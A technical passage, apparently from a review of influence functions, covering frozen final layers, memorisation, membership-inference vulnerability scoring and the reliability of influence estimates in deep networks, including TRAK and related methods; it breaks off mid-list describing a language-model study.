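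In a search, second-order estimates can give a group a higher score for containing similar examples. But a group's score is then no longer the sum of its members' scores, so sorting examples by score doesn't find the best group. Basu and colleagues use an optimisation method instead, and report that it selects more influential groups. One refit can confirm that a group matters, but because none of these practical searches is certain to find the best group, a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the result is robust.

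## Applying the estimate to a frozen final layer

The final layer of most neural networks is linear. The layers below it, called the feature extractor, turn an input x, such as an image or a sentence, into a vector φ(x) of perhaps 2,048 numbers, and the final layer multiplies that vector by its weights. If the extractor's weights stay fixed, φ(x) can be treated as a row of input data. Fitting the final layer with squared loss is then linear regression, and fitting it with the usual classification loss is logistic regression, or softmax regression when there are more than two classes. The earlier results for these models therefore apply, with φ(xᵢ) in place of xᵢ. Rubinstein and Hopkins's 2025 tests on photographs used features from a fixed extractor.

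The influence estimate H⁻¹gᵢ predicts how removing example i and refitting the final layer would change that layer's parameters, with the extractor left unchanged. This is the whole effect of the removal only if the extractor was not trained on example i.

### Which data trained the extractor

Suppose a hospital takes an extractor that another organisation trained on general photographs, and fits a final layer to its own images of blood cells. The extractor wasn't trained on those images, so removing one can't change the features and affects only the fit of the final layer. The estimate is therefore as accurate as it would be for any other logistic regression with the same features.

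If the same examples trained both the extractor and the final layer, retraining the whole network without one example would change the features too. Both the final-layer estimate and an exact refit of the layer leave out this change, so comparing them can't reveal the omission. A certificate that an example has been removed from the final layer also doesn't cover the example's effect on the features.

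A common hand-built feature shows how large the omission can be. Suppose we predict delivery times in days for three towns from one feature, the average time in the town's training rows. Town A has times of 1 and 3, town B has 3 and 5, and town C has one row with a time of 12. The feature values are 2, 4 and 12, and a regression through the origin has a slope of exactly 1, so the model predicts 12 days for town C.

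Suppose we remove town C's only row. With the features frozen, the row's residual is 0, so its gradient and the influence estimate are 0. Refitting doesn't change the slope, and the prediction stays at 12. But if we also recompute the feature, town C has no rows left, so it gets the overall average of the others, 3. The slope is still 1, so the prediction falls from 12 to 3. The row's leverage is 144/184 ≈ 0.78, but correcting for it still gives an estimate of 0, because the original feature equals the label and leaves no residual.

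A formula for the missing part follows from work on a related problem. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, estimated how examples used to train an extractor affect a model that someone later builds on top of it. Let δ be the shift in the extractor's weights after a removal. Let K hold the mixed second derivatives of the final layer's objective, taken once with respect to the final layer's weights and once with respect to the extractor's. For an example used in both stages, setting the slope of the retained objective to zero gives

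shift in the final layer ≈ H⁻¹(gᵢ − Kδ)

The frozen-layer estimate assumes δ is zero. It also ignores the change in the test input's own features, which moved the prediction for town C. For an example that trained only the extractor, gᵢ drops out and δ is the only source of influence. Chen and colleagues studied this case. Estimating δ requires an influence estimate for the extractor itself, with all the difficulties of a deep network.

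### Preparing the layer

The first step is to run every training and test example through the extractor once and store the features. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and augmentation, which randomly crops or flips images, should be off. Otherwise the features change from one pass to the next and the regression has no fixed dataset. Batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages over a batch, should use its stored averages, because otherwise an example's features depend on the rest of its batch. If augmentation matters for the task, one can store several altered copies of each image as separate rows. Removing an image then means removing all its copies, so the results for groups of examples apply.

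The next step is to refit the final layer on the stored features with an L2 penalty until the summed gradient, including the penalty's, is much smaller than the gradient of one example.

The refit is needed even though the network already has a trained final layer. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that this layer has seldom converged by the end of training. Training often stops after a fixed number of passes through the data, and the noise from small batches keeps moving the weights until then. With dropout or augmentation, training minimises the average loss over randomly altered features, so even a fully converged layer would have a nonzero gradient on the stored features. If the classes are separable and there is no penalty, the loss has no minimum.

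The refitted layer differs slightly from the original, and the estimates describe the refitted one. Before using them to explain a prediction by the original network, it makes sense to check that both layers give similar probabilities for that input.

A softmax layer needs the penalty even when the classes aren't separable. Softmax converts one score per class into probabilities, and adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So adding the same vector to every class's weights doesn't change the loss. With 2,048 features, this gives 2,048 directions with no curvature, however many examples there are, so H has no inverse. An L2 penalty gives these directions a curvature of λ. Fixing one class's weights at zero would also remove these directions, but the penalty would then treat the classes unequally.

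The last step is to compute the leverages at the refitted weights. With 2,048 features and only a few thousand examples, the leverages can easily be large enough to require the rescaled estimate.

### What the calculation takes

The number of classes matters more than the size of the network, because the extractor runs only once per example. These are the sizes for a layer on 2,048 features, ignoring intercepts:

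| Final layer | Weights | Entries in H | Memory, double precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 2,048 | 4.2 million | 34 MB |
| 10 classes | 20,480 | 420 million | 3.4 GB |
| 100 classes | 204,800 | 42 billion | 340 GB |
| 1,000 classes | 2,048,000 | 4.2 trillion | 34 TB |

Factoring H is practical for the first two rows. For 1,000 classes, conjugate gradients can avoid building H. With 1.28 million training images, one product of H with a vector takes about 5 trillion multiplications, which is manageable on a modern graphics processor. Leverages are harder to compute. An example's leverage in a softmax layer is a matrix with one row and one column per class. Computing it exactly requires solving about as many linear systems as there are classes, which is feasible for a few suspicious examples but not for a million.

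The other option is a structured approximation. Each example's curvature combines the product φφᵀ of its features with a matrix that depends on its predicted probabilities. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) averages these two parts separately, which reduces the Hessian from 4.2 trillion numbers to about 5 million. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) point out in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* that the exact Hessian doesn't separate this way, because the matrix of probabilities differs between examples. A confidently classified example adds almost no curvature to H, but K-FAC gives its features as much weight as any other example's. The error could therefore be large when the model is confident about some kinds of input and unsure about others.

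A linear regression on 0/1 class labels avoids the problem, provided it is accurate enough for the task. All the classes share one 2,048 × 2,048 Hessian, each example has a single leverage, and the predicted shift after removing one example is exact.

### Representer points

Yeh and colleagues proposed a much faster way to attribute a final layer's predictions in 2018. Their method, representer points, starts from the fact that the gradients of the examples and the penalty cancel at the minimum. With summed losses, the derivation that Hammoudeh and Lowd give becomes

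Σgᵢ + λθ̂ = 0, so θ̂ = −Σgᵢ/λ

The weights are therefore a sum with one term per training example, and so is every score the layer produces. An example contributes a lot to a test input's score if the layer fits it badly and its features resemble the test input's. Computing the contributions takes only dot products, so the method is several orders of magnitude faster than influence functions.

However, an example's term differs from the effect of removing the example. Deleting the term would shift the weights by gᵢ/λ, which is the influence estimate with H replaced by λI. This ignores the curvature of the data, and therefore how the other examples limit the shift. In the earlier regression on (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 8), a penalty of λ = 10 gives a slope of 1.15. The last point's term is 1.36, but removing the point lowers the slope by only 0.567. With λ = 0.1, the term grows to 75,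 while the actual drop is 0.535.

Representer points split the fitted weights into contributions from each training example, but when the penalty is weak, the size of a contribution is a poor guide to the effect of removing that example. They also require the final layer to be at the minimum of its penalized loss, so Yeh and colleagues recommended freezing the extractor and training the layer further first. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that methods of this kind tend to select the training examples with the largest losses, so different test inputs from one class get nearly the same list. A later variant by Sui and colleagues reduces this tendency and doesn't require the extra training.

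### How much the features absorb

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, compared the effect of retraining a whole network with the effect of refitting only its final layer. They measured memorisation, which they defined for a training example as

P(correct on the example, after training with it) − P(correct on the example, after training without it)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. If networks classify an image correctly in 95% of the runs that include it and in 20% of the runs that don't, its memorisation is 0.75.

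Removing each example in turn and retraining many times would have taken millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small photographs in 100 classes. Each network was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on 70% of the photographs. Each photograph was therefore used to train about 2,800 networks and left out of about 1,200, so the same 4,000 networks provided an estimate for every photograph.

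To save training time, they then trained one ResNet-50 on the whole training set, stored its features and fitted 4,000 linear classifiers to random 70% subsets. This reduced the training time by a factor of 720, but almost all the memorisation disappeared. The number of photographs with a memorisation above 0.25 fell from 18,099 with whole networks to 38 with linear classifiers.

Both counts come from actual retraining, so even a perfect estimate for the final layer would miss nearly all of this memorisation, probably because the features already contain what the network learned from the photographs. Networks trained on 70% of the data averaged 72.3% on the test set. The linear classifiers averaged 75.8%, close to the 75.9% of the network trained on everything, so withholding 30% of the photographs from them hardly mattered. Feldman and Zhang conclude that the extractor places a memorised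 photograph close to others of its class, so a linear classifier gets it right without having trained on it.

The measure captures only whether a prediction is correct. Refitting the final layer could raise a photograph's loss without changing the predicted class, so the gap may be less extreme when measured by loss than 18,099 against 38.

The shortcut also did badly at identifying which training photographs affect predictions on other photographs. Feldman and Zhang defined a training photograph's influence on a test photograph in the same way, as the difference it makes to the probability of classifying the test photograph correctly. With whole networks, they found 1,015 pairs of the same class in which the training photograph was memorised and its influence was at least 0.15. The two photographs in a pair usually looked alike. Linear classifiers produced 457 pairs above the same influence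 threshold, but most had no visible similarity, and their influence values agreed poorly with those from whole networks.

Sampling noise can't explain such a large disagreement. When Feldman and Zhang ran the whole-network selection twice, with 2,000 networks each time, about 82% of the pairs in each set also appeared in the other. The shortcut also missed large effects. Removing all the training photographs in the 1,015 pairs and retraining whole networks lowered accuracy on the affected test photographs from 72% to 45%.

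### What the final layer cannot show

Training an extractor to separate classes does little to preserve other information. Two photographs of dogs, one on a beach and one in a kitchen, can have nearly the same features, and an estimate computed from the final layer then can't distinguish which of them mattered for a particular prediction. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, Yeh and colleagues later acknowledged this weakness in their own method, writing that final-layer features can be "too reductive".

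Hammoudeh and Lowd also found in earlier work that some attacks on training data are clearly visible in a network's final layer, while others are visible only in its first, even with the same architecture and dataset. Screening for poisoned examples with final-layer scores alone could therefore miss the attacks that are visible only in the first layer.

Kounavis, Dia and Ramazanli (2023), in *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization*, prove a theorem that gives the exact ratio between the final-layer influence estimate and the whole-network estimate in terms of the directions and curvatures of the full Hessian. The ratio is close to 1 if the directions with the least curvature lie almost entirely within the final layer's weights and the terms that involve the extractor are negligible. If some of those directions involve the extractor,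 the final-layer estimate leaves out a large part of the whole-network estimate, because a small pull moves the weights furthest in the directions with the least curvature.

The estimated shift in a final-layer weight can change sign when the estimate also includes the extractor. Suppose a network has one final-layer weight and one extractor weight, with curvatures of 2 and 1 and a mixed second derivative of 1. A training example's gradient is 1 for the final-layer weight and 2 for the extractor weight. The final-layer estimate of the shift is 1/2. Estimating both weights together gives a shift of −1 for the final-layer weight and 3 for the extractor weight.

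The theorem's condition seems hard to meet in a large network. A 100-class final layer on a ResNet-50 has about 200,000 of the network's more than 20 million weights. The loss surfaces of deep networks are also often flat in many directions, most of which probably involve the extractor. Even when the condition holds, the theorem only compares one estimate with another. Kounavis and colleagues state that the final-layer score doesn't measure the effect of removing an example when the classifier and extractor were trained together.

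### Finding examples at risk of exposure

Dorseuil and colleagues got a more favourable result when they studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. The strongest attack they tested compares an example's loss under many models trained with it and many trained without it. Training those models takes a lot of computation, so the researchers asked whether a score from a single trained network could identify the most vulnerable examples.

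Their score is the estimated rise in an example's own loss after its removal, gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, computed for the final layer only. For a binary layer this becomes

(pᵢ − yᵢ)²/(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) × hᵢ

An example scores highly if the layer fits it badly and its features are unusual. Dividing the estimate by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the example's leverage, gives a Newton-step version. Both versions still contain the chain-rule error. With squared loss and a leverage of 0.5, the original estimate gives a third of the actual rise in loss, and the Newton-step version gives two thirds.

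To find out which examples were really vulnerable, they trained 200 networks on random halves of each dataset and measured how often the attack succeeded on each example. In two settings, they also computed the score with the Hessian of the whole network. The table shows how many of the 1% most vulnerable examples were in each score's top 1%, along with the Spearman correlation over all examples.

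| Score | CIFAR-10 photographs: found | Correlation | California house prices: found | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 17% | 0.81 | 23% | 0.28 |
| Final-layer influence | 24% | 0.81 | 46% | 0.30 |
| Final-layer Newton step | 26% | 0.81 | 46% | 0.30 |
| Whole-network influence | 15% | 0.82 | 25% | 0.27 |

For CIFAR-10, scoring one network took 30 seconds with the final layer and over two hours with the whole network. The final-layer scores found more of the most vulnerable examples, although the correlations over all examples were about equal. Dorseuil and colleagues put less weight on the correlations because the attack does little better than guessing on many examples, and the order among those is mostly noise.

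In seven of eight combinations of dataset and model, the final-layer scores identified more of the most vulnerable examples than the training loss did. Dorseuil and colleagues counted how many of the most vulnerable 1% of examples were in each score's top 5%, so guessing would find 5% of them. The two settings with a truly frozen extractor gave the best and worst results. The Newton-step score found 90% on blood-cell images but only 8% on film-review sentences with features from BERT, slightly fewer than the loss. They suspect that the BERT layer had learned very little, and few examples were vulnerable in the first place. The low figure does not necessarily mean that the score estimated the removal effect poorly, because attack success is a different quantity.

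The scores also did worse than the loss in a test on ImageNet-100, a larger set of photographs, finding 18% to 19% against 22%. Some of the networks in this test fitted their training data almost perfectly. The leverages added little information because they ranked the examples in nearly the same order as the loss, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 on CIFAR-100. Dorseuil and colleagues also used K-FAC in this test, which may have contributed to the poor result.

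### Why both findings can hold

Feldman and Zhang showed that refitting the final layer produces almost none of the memorisation that training the whole network does. Dorseuil and colleagues showed that final-layer scores are useful for ranking examples by vulnerability. These results are compatible because estimates that are far too small can still put examples in the right order.

An unusual photograph that the network had to memorise may still have a slightly higher loss and slightly odder features than a typical one. These differences could be enough to place it near the top of a list ranked by estimated influence, even if refitting the final layer without it would barely change the prediction.

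The comparison with whole-network influence is also weaker evidence for the final layer than it looks. Dorseuil and colleagues added damping of 10 to the Hessian to make the whole-network calculation converge, and they acknowledge that this changes the estimates. The damped inverse Hessian divides the gradient by about 10 in every direction with a curvature far below 10, so the estimate loses most of the information about which directions are flat. The final-layer score did better than this heavily distorted estimate, but the comparison doesn't show how it would do against an accurate one.

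Finally, the study scored only each example's effect on itself. It gives no evidence about which training examples are responsible for a prediction on a new input, where Feldman and Zhang found poor agreement. For a jointly trained network, final-layer scores are therefore reasonable for choosing examples to inspect, but not for predicting how much removing an example would change the model or for explaining an individual test prediction.

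Another result from Dorseuil and colleagues suggests a partial remedy. They also scored examples that a network had *not* trained on, adapting the formula to adding an example instead of removing one. The Newton-step score then found 79% of the most vulnerable examples on CIFAR-10, up from 63%, and 48% on CIFAR-100, up from 37%. The gain was only about 5 percentage points on the blood-cell images, where the extractor was frozen anyway, which fits the idea that training on an example hides some of its traces in the features. However, the house-price network was not frozen and also gained only about 5 points, so this explanation is uncertain.

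One could use the same idea for attribution by training an extractor on half the data and fitting the final layer to the other half. Removing an example from the second half then doesn't change the features, so the final-layer estimate covers the whole effect of the removal. However, the extractor would be weaker, and the model would differ from the one trained on all the data.

### Partial fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

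Many practitioners fine-tune some of a pretrained extractor's upper layers on the new task's data. The features then depend on the examples whose removal we want to study, so the final-layer estimate again covers only part of the effect. The size of the missing part should depend on how much fine-tuning changed the features.

A simple check is to fit a final layer to the original extractor's features and compare its accuracy with the fine-tuned model's. If the accuracy is nearly as good, the simpler model may be worth using instead, since its influence estimates describe the whole effect of removing training data. If fine-tuning improved accuracy a lot, the updated layers matter to the model's performance, and the final-layer estimate leaves out how a removal would change them. An influence estimate could instead cover all the updated weights, but these form a small nonlinear network, so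 the guarantees for convex models no longer apply.

Chen and colleagues discuss a further complication in estimating the influence of *pretraining* examples. If the fine-tuning objective were strongly convex, training would reach the same minimum from any starting point, so the pretraining examples would have no influence on the result. In deep networks, the starting point matters a great deal. They therefore approximate fine-tuning by adding a weak penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights, so that the final model depends on those weights and, through them, on the pretraining examples. They report that their predictions correlated well with the actual effects.

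Low-rank adapters leave the original weights fixed and add a correction to some weight matrices. The correction is the product BA of two thin matrices, and only B and A are trained. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, this means 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Even so, adapters inside the extractor change the features of every input rather than leaving them almost frozen, and the same examples trained those adapters.

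The problem also remains non-convex with fewer weights. Because B and A are multiplied together, doubling one and halving the other gives the same model. An L2 penalty settles their relative size, but rotating the eight columns of B and the eight rows of A together still changes neither the model nor the penalty. The Hessian for the adapter's weights is therefore singular even with L2 regularisation, and inverting it requires damping. The Hessian is also still large, with about 4.3 billion entries for this one matrix.

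If the only adapter is on the final layer and A stays fixed at its initial values, the layer's scores are linear in B, so training B is a softmax regression on the eight features Aφ(x), plus a fixed offset from the original weights. With an L2 penalty on B, the influence estimate, the leverages and the Newton step work as they do for any other frozen final layer.

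## Judging estimates for a whole deep network

When training updates every layer of a network, tests that compared influence estimates with retraining have found anything from close agreement to none. The estimates do get worse in deep networks, but part of the variation comes from how researchers retrained the network and which examples they compared.

### How the assumptions break

A deep network's loss has many minima. Two training runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, can end at different weights with similar losses. As a result, changing the seed may alter a prediction more than removing an example does.

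The loss is also nearly flat in many directions. In others it curves downwards, which can give the estimate the wrong sign. Suppose the curvature in one direction is −0.5 and an example's gradient there is 1. Gradient descent on this example lowers the weight, so training without it leaves the weight higher. But the formula gives 1/(−0.5) = −2, which predicts a lower weight.

Damping corrects the sign only if it exceeds the strongest downward curvature. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues) reports a downward curvature of about −5 in a ResNet whose regularisation was only of order 10⁻⁴. Damping above 5 would fix the sign but distort the estimates, as it did for Dorseuil and colleagues.

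A common alternative replaces H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the weights. With the usual losses, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but some can be zero, so it needs some damping too.

Training also usually stops before the minimum, which leaves a gradient that has nothing to do with the removed example.

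In theory, the influence formula can hold even without convexity. Schioppa and colleagues consider a network at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, with no exactly flat direction. They prove that slightly reducing an example's weight moves the stationary point along a smooth path, and that the influence formula gives the path's initial direction. However, a new training run is not guaranteed to end at the shifted point.

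### The early tests

Koh and Liang (2017) tested influence estimates on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, with about 2,600 weights. The estimates agreed well with the results of retraining, which started from the trained weights rather than from scratch. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, described this as one of the few successes on a deep network and investigated how far it extended.

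They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, using networks small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay (an L2 penalty on the weights) and 0.508 without it. They inverted the Hessian directly, so an inaccurate solver can't explain the drop. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular and needed damping, and the estimated parameter shifts differed greatly in size from the actual ones. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units also lowered the correlation, from 0.82 to 0.56.

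Basu and colleagues then trained larger networks on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. For each network, they took the 40 training images with the most influence on one test image. They removed each in turn, each time retraining from the trained weights for 6% of the original number of steps. The table shows some of the Pearson correlations.

| Data and network | Highest-loss test image | Median-loss test image | Highest-loss image, no weight decay |
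|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2,600 weights | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| MNIST, LeNet (44,000 weights) | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| MNIST, VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| MNIST, ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The influence estimates for the small network were good for both test images, but only with weight decay. The estimates for VGG13 were better without it on both datasets, so weight decay doesn't always help. Basu and colleagues used the same weight decay strength for every architecture and suspect that some needed a different one.

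On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15 for both test images. After removing each training image, they trained the network for two more passes through the data. The same extra training with nothing removed lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.679. Removing one image out of 1.2 million would probably change the loss much less, so this comparison could hardly have shown a high correlation even if the estimates had been perfect.

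### How the choice of examples changes the result

On MNIST, switching from the highest-loss test image to one with the median loss lowered LeNet's correlation from 0.83 to 0.28. Even for the small convolutional network, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across a set of high-loss test images. A result for one or two test images is therefore weak evidence about the rest.

The accuracy of the estimates also depends on which training examples are chosen. Basu and colleagues compared the 100 most influential images for the small network with 100 from around the 30th percentile of the influence scores. The estimates were good for the top images and much worse for the others.

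Part of that drop would occur even if the estimates were equally accurate for both groups, because they varied less in the lower group. Suppose each actual effect is the estimate plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 1. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 5, the Pearson correlation is 0.98. If they have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.45, even though the errors are the same size. High correlations among the top examples support using the estimates to find influential examples, but they don't mean the whole ranking is reliable.

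Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues suspected that the testing procedure was at fault. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), they repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth on the Spearman correlation. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition.

This is a reasonable warning about single runs, but the two experiments are not directly comparable. Epifano and colleagues computed influence only for the final layer and, on Iris, retrained only that layer. Fixing the other layers makes the problem convex, so depth should matter less. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation. Basu and colleagues found better agreement on CIFAR-10, where the Pearson correlation for the highest-loss test image was above 0.6 for most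 networks trained with weight decay.

Epifano and colleagues also tracked the test loss during retraining. It settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST. They took the jump as a sign that the network had left its original minimum. If so, the retrained model differed from the original for reasons other than the removed image.

### Five differences between the estimate and retraining

Bae and colleagues separated these causes. They started from full retraining, changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence estimate, and measured how far the network's outputs moved at each step.

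The warm-start gap is the difference between the results of retraining from the original random weights and retraining from the trained ones. Both give the same answer if there is a single minimum, but in a deep network they can reach different minima. Basu and colleagues had found little difference between the two, but Bae and colleagues often found this to be the largest gap.

The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding α to the diagonal of the Hessian has the same effect as adding a penalty of (α/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² to the retraining objective, where θˢ are the trained weights. This penalty pulls the weights toward θˢ, and real retraining doesn't include it.

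The non-convergence gap arises because retraining also finishes the original network's incomplete training. To remove this effect, Bae and colleagues replaced the training loss with one that is already minimized at θˢ.

Linearisation error comes from treating the outputs as linear in the weights and the loss as quadratic in the outputs. The exact solution of this simplified problem is the damped influence estimate computed with the Gauss–Newton matrix. Solver error arises when an iterative method only approximates that solution.

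For each model, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives the average distance between the outputs at each step. Outputs differ in scale between models, so the numbers can only be compared within a row.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer and Diabetes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
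| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The logistic regressions served as a control. They had L2 regularisation and had converged, so the first three gaps should have vanished, and they did. In the deep networks, those three gaps accounted for most of the difference between the estimates and the results of retraining. A more accurate solver would therefore bring the estimates only a little closer to the actual effects.

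The near-zero linearisation errors are weak evidence that the approximation is good. Removing one example while holding the rest of the network close to its old state hardly changes the outputs, so even a poor approximation of that change would have a small absolute error.

In further tests on a network trained on MNIST digits, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five differences. Greater width reduced the linearisation error, while depth had no clear effect. More damping reduced the solver and linearisation errors but widened the proximity gap, so the estimate more accurately approximated a quantity that was further from the result of retraining.

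### The question the estimate does answer

Bae and colleagues call the result of retraining with the first three changes the proximal Bregman response function. In the summed form used here, it gives the weights that minimise

Σⱼ Dⱼ(θ) − ℓᵢ(θ) + (α/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Dⱼ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the network's output on training example j has moved from its output at θˢ. If y is the new output and yˢ the old one, then

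Dⱼ = ℓⱼ(y) − ℓⱼ(yˢ) − ∇ℓⱼ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

For squared loss, this is ½(y − yˢ)², and the label drops out. The first term therefore acts like training on the network's own predictions instead of the true labels. The second term pushes the weights away from fitting example i, and the third keeps them close to θˢ. Together, the terms describe how the network would change if it had to unlearn example i while otherwise staying as it is.

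The earlier example of fitting θ to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 shows the difference. The minimum is at 4, but suppose training stopped at 3.5 and we use damping of 5. Unlearning the 10 in this way changes θ by −0.72, and the influence estimate is within 10% of that, at −0.65. If we instead delete the 10 and train to the minimum, θ changes by −1.0, with +0.5 from finishing the original training and −1.5 from the removal. The estimate is less than half the size of the removal's effect.

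On MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared the estimated changes in test loss with this response and with retraining from scratch for five networks, including LeNet, VGG13 and ResNet-20. The Pearson correlations were between 0.81 and 0.99 for this response, but between −0.55 and 0.45 for retraining. The retraining correlations are even lower than Basu and colleagues' figures, probably in part because Bae and colleagues removed random examples instead of the most influential ones.

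The estimates did not always rank the effects as well as the Pearson correlations suggest. For LeNet, the Spearman correlation with the new response was only 0.52, although the linearisation and solver errors were at most 0.001. Even small errors can put effects in the wrong order when the effects are tiny.

Some of the agreement is built in, because Bae and colleagues defined the new response to leave out the three largest gaps. They also ran a test closer to real retraining, which gave intermediate results. They trained the network further with all the data, did the same without one example, and took the difference. Across four datasets, Pearson correlations with the influence estimates ranged from 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for the usual retraining from the trained weights. This suggests that unfinished training explains much of the poor agreement in the usual test.

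Answering the new question is enough for some uses but not others. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in a subset of MNIST, then ranked all the images by each one's predicted effect on its own loss. The top 20% by the new response included more than 80% of the wrong labels, and the influence estimates were similarly useful. But someone who needs to know what the network would have predicted without training on certain data still needs the actual effect.

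### Why the prediction fades during further training

Schioppa and colleagues looked at how long an estimate stays valid if training continues after a change to the data. Let dₜ be the first-order difference in the weights after t steps of gradient descent without example i. At learning rate η, each step updates it as follows:

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − ηHₜdₜ + ηgₜ

Here Hₜ is the Hessian and gₜ is the removed example's gradient, both at step t of the original run. The last term is the difference that leaving the example out adds at that step. The middle term shrinks or amplifies the difference already built up, depending on the curvature.

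With one weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a constant gradient of 1, a curvature of 2 makes the difference settle at 0.5, which equals the influence estimate H⁻¹g. With a curvature of −0.5, the difference grows without limit and exceeds 260 after 100 steps, while H⁻¹g is −2. TracIn, a popular method that adds up products of gradients over training, leaves out the curvature term, so it would give a difference of 10 after 100 steps in both cases.

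A first-order estimate is reliable only if the difference between the two training runs stays small. Schioppa and colleagues prove an upper bound on that difference that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. They describe the bound as pessimistic, but they report that predictions for BERT and ResNet models became less accurate as training went on, even with the randomness of training held fixed. Fixing the seed therefore isn't enough to make the estimates reliable over a long run.

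Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a short period of fine-tuning on changed data, but not the effect of retraining in general. They therefore used influence functions to correct wrong predictions in language and image tasks by taking a few fine-tuning steps on the influential examples, without retraining the model.

### Differentiating through the training run

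Some newer methods follow the update above through training instead of using only the final weights. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative through an entire training run. SOURCE (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) saves computation by dividing the run into segments and treating the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each. Neither method needs a convex loss or a run that has converged.

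Ilyas and Engstrom describe MAGIC's accuracy as near-optimal for predicting how one particular training run would have turned out with some of the data removed and the same random choices. This target is well defined but harder to use if the next run will have a different seed. The prediction is also linear in the example weights, so it can fail for large removals or for runs in which small differences grow quickly.

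Sindlinger and colleagues note that MAGIC and SOURCE may agree more closely with leave-one-out retraining, but they left both out of their study because neither scales well to many test queries.

Distributional attribution, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed in 2025, accounts for the seed by targeting the effect of removing data on the whole distribution of a model's outputs over repeated training runs. Suppose every run gives a test label a probability of 0.5. Without a certain training example, half the runs give it 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The average hasn't changed, but a single retraining would show a fall or rise of 0.4, depending on the seed. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score also uses many runs, but it compares only averages, so it would miss this change.

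### TRAK's reduction to logistic regression

TRAK, the attribution method that Park and colleagues built on Pregibon's formula, simplifies the network until a formula for logistic regression applies. It starts with the log-odds f that the network gives to the correct label, and replaces them with a linear approximation around the trained weights:

fⱼ(θ) ≈ fⱼ(θˢ) + ∇fⱼ(θˢ)ᵀ(θ − θˢ)

The gradient ∇fⱼ(θˢ) is now a fixed list of numbers for each example, like a row of input features. The loss is log(1 + exp(−fⱼ)), so fitting θ is a logistic regression with a fixed offset for each example. A frozen final layer gives the same kind of model, but TRAK's features describe how the output depends on the weights in every layer.

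Each row has as many entries as the network has weights, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to reduce it to perhaps a few thousand numbers, which approximately preserves the dot products between rows. TRAK then applies a simplified version of the one-step formula, without the weights pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in the curvature or the division by 1 − hᵢ. With 50,000 examples and 4,096 compressed features, the average leverage is at most about 8%, so omitting the division usually makes little difference, though it could matter for unusual examples. Finally, TRAK averages the results over several networks trained on random subsets of the data to reduce the noise from any one run.

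TRAK's main assumption is that removing an example would leave the gradient features nearly unchanged. Very wide networks come closest to meeting this assumption, which fits Bae and colleagues' finding that width reduces the linearisation error. In a network that learns new features during training, retraining without an example could change the features, and the logistic regression would not account for that change. TRAK also assumes that the trained weights are close to the minimum of this regression and that the compression keeps the directions that matter.

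### Searching for removed language data

In 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues asked whether influence methods can find training data that a language model demonstrably learned from. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, or pieces of words. For each property they studied, they also trained a model on data without the sentences that showed that property.

Four of the properties were grammatical:

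- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars"
- word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?", which linguists study as wh-island effects
- negative polarity items, such as "anymore", which normally need a negation
- reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself"

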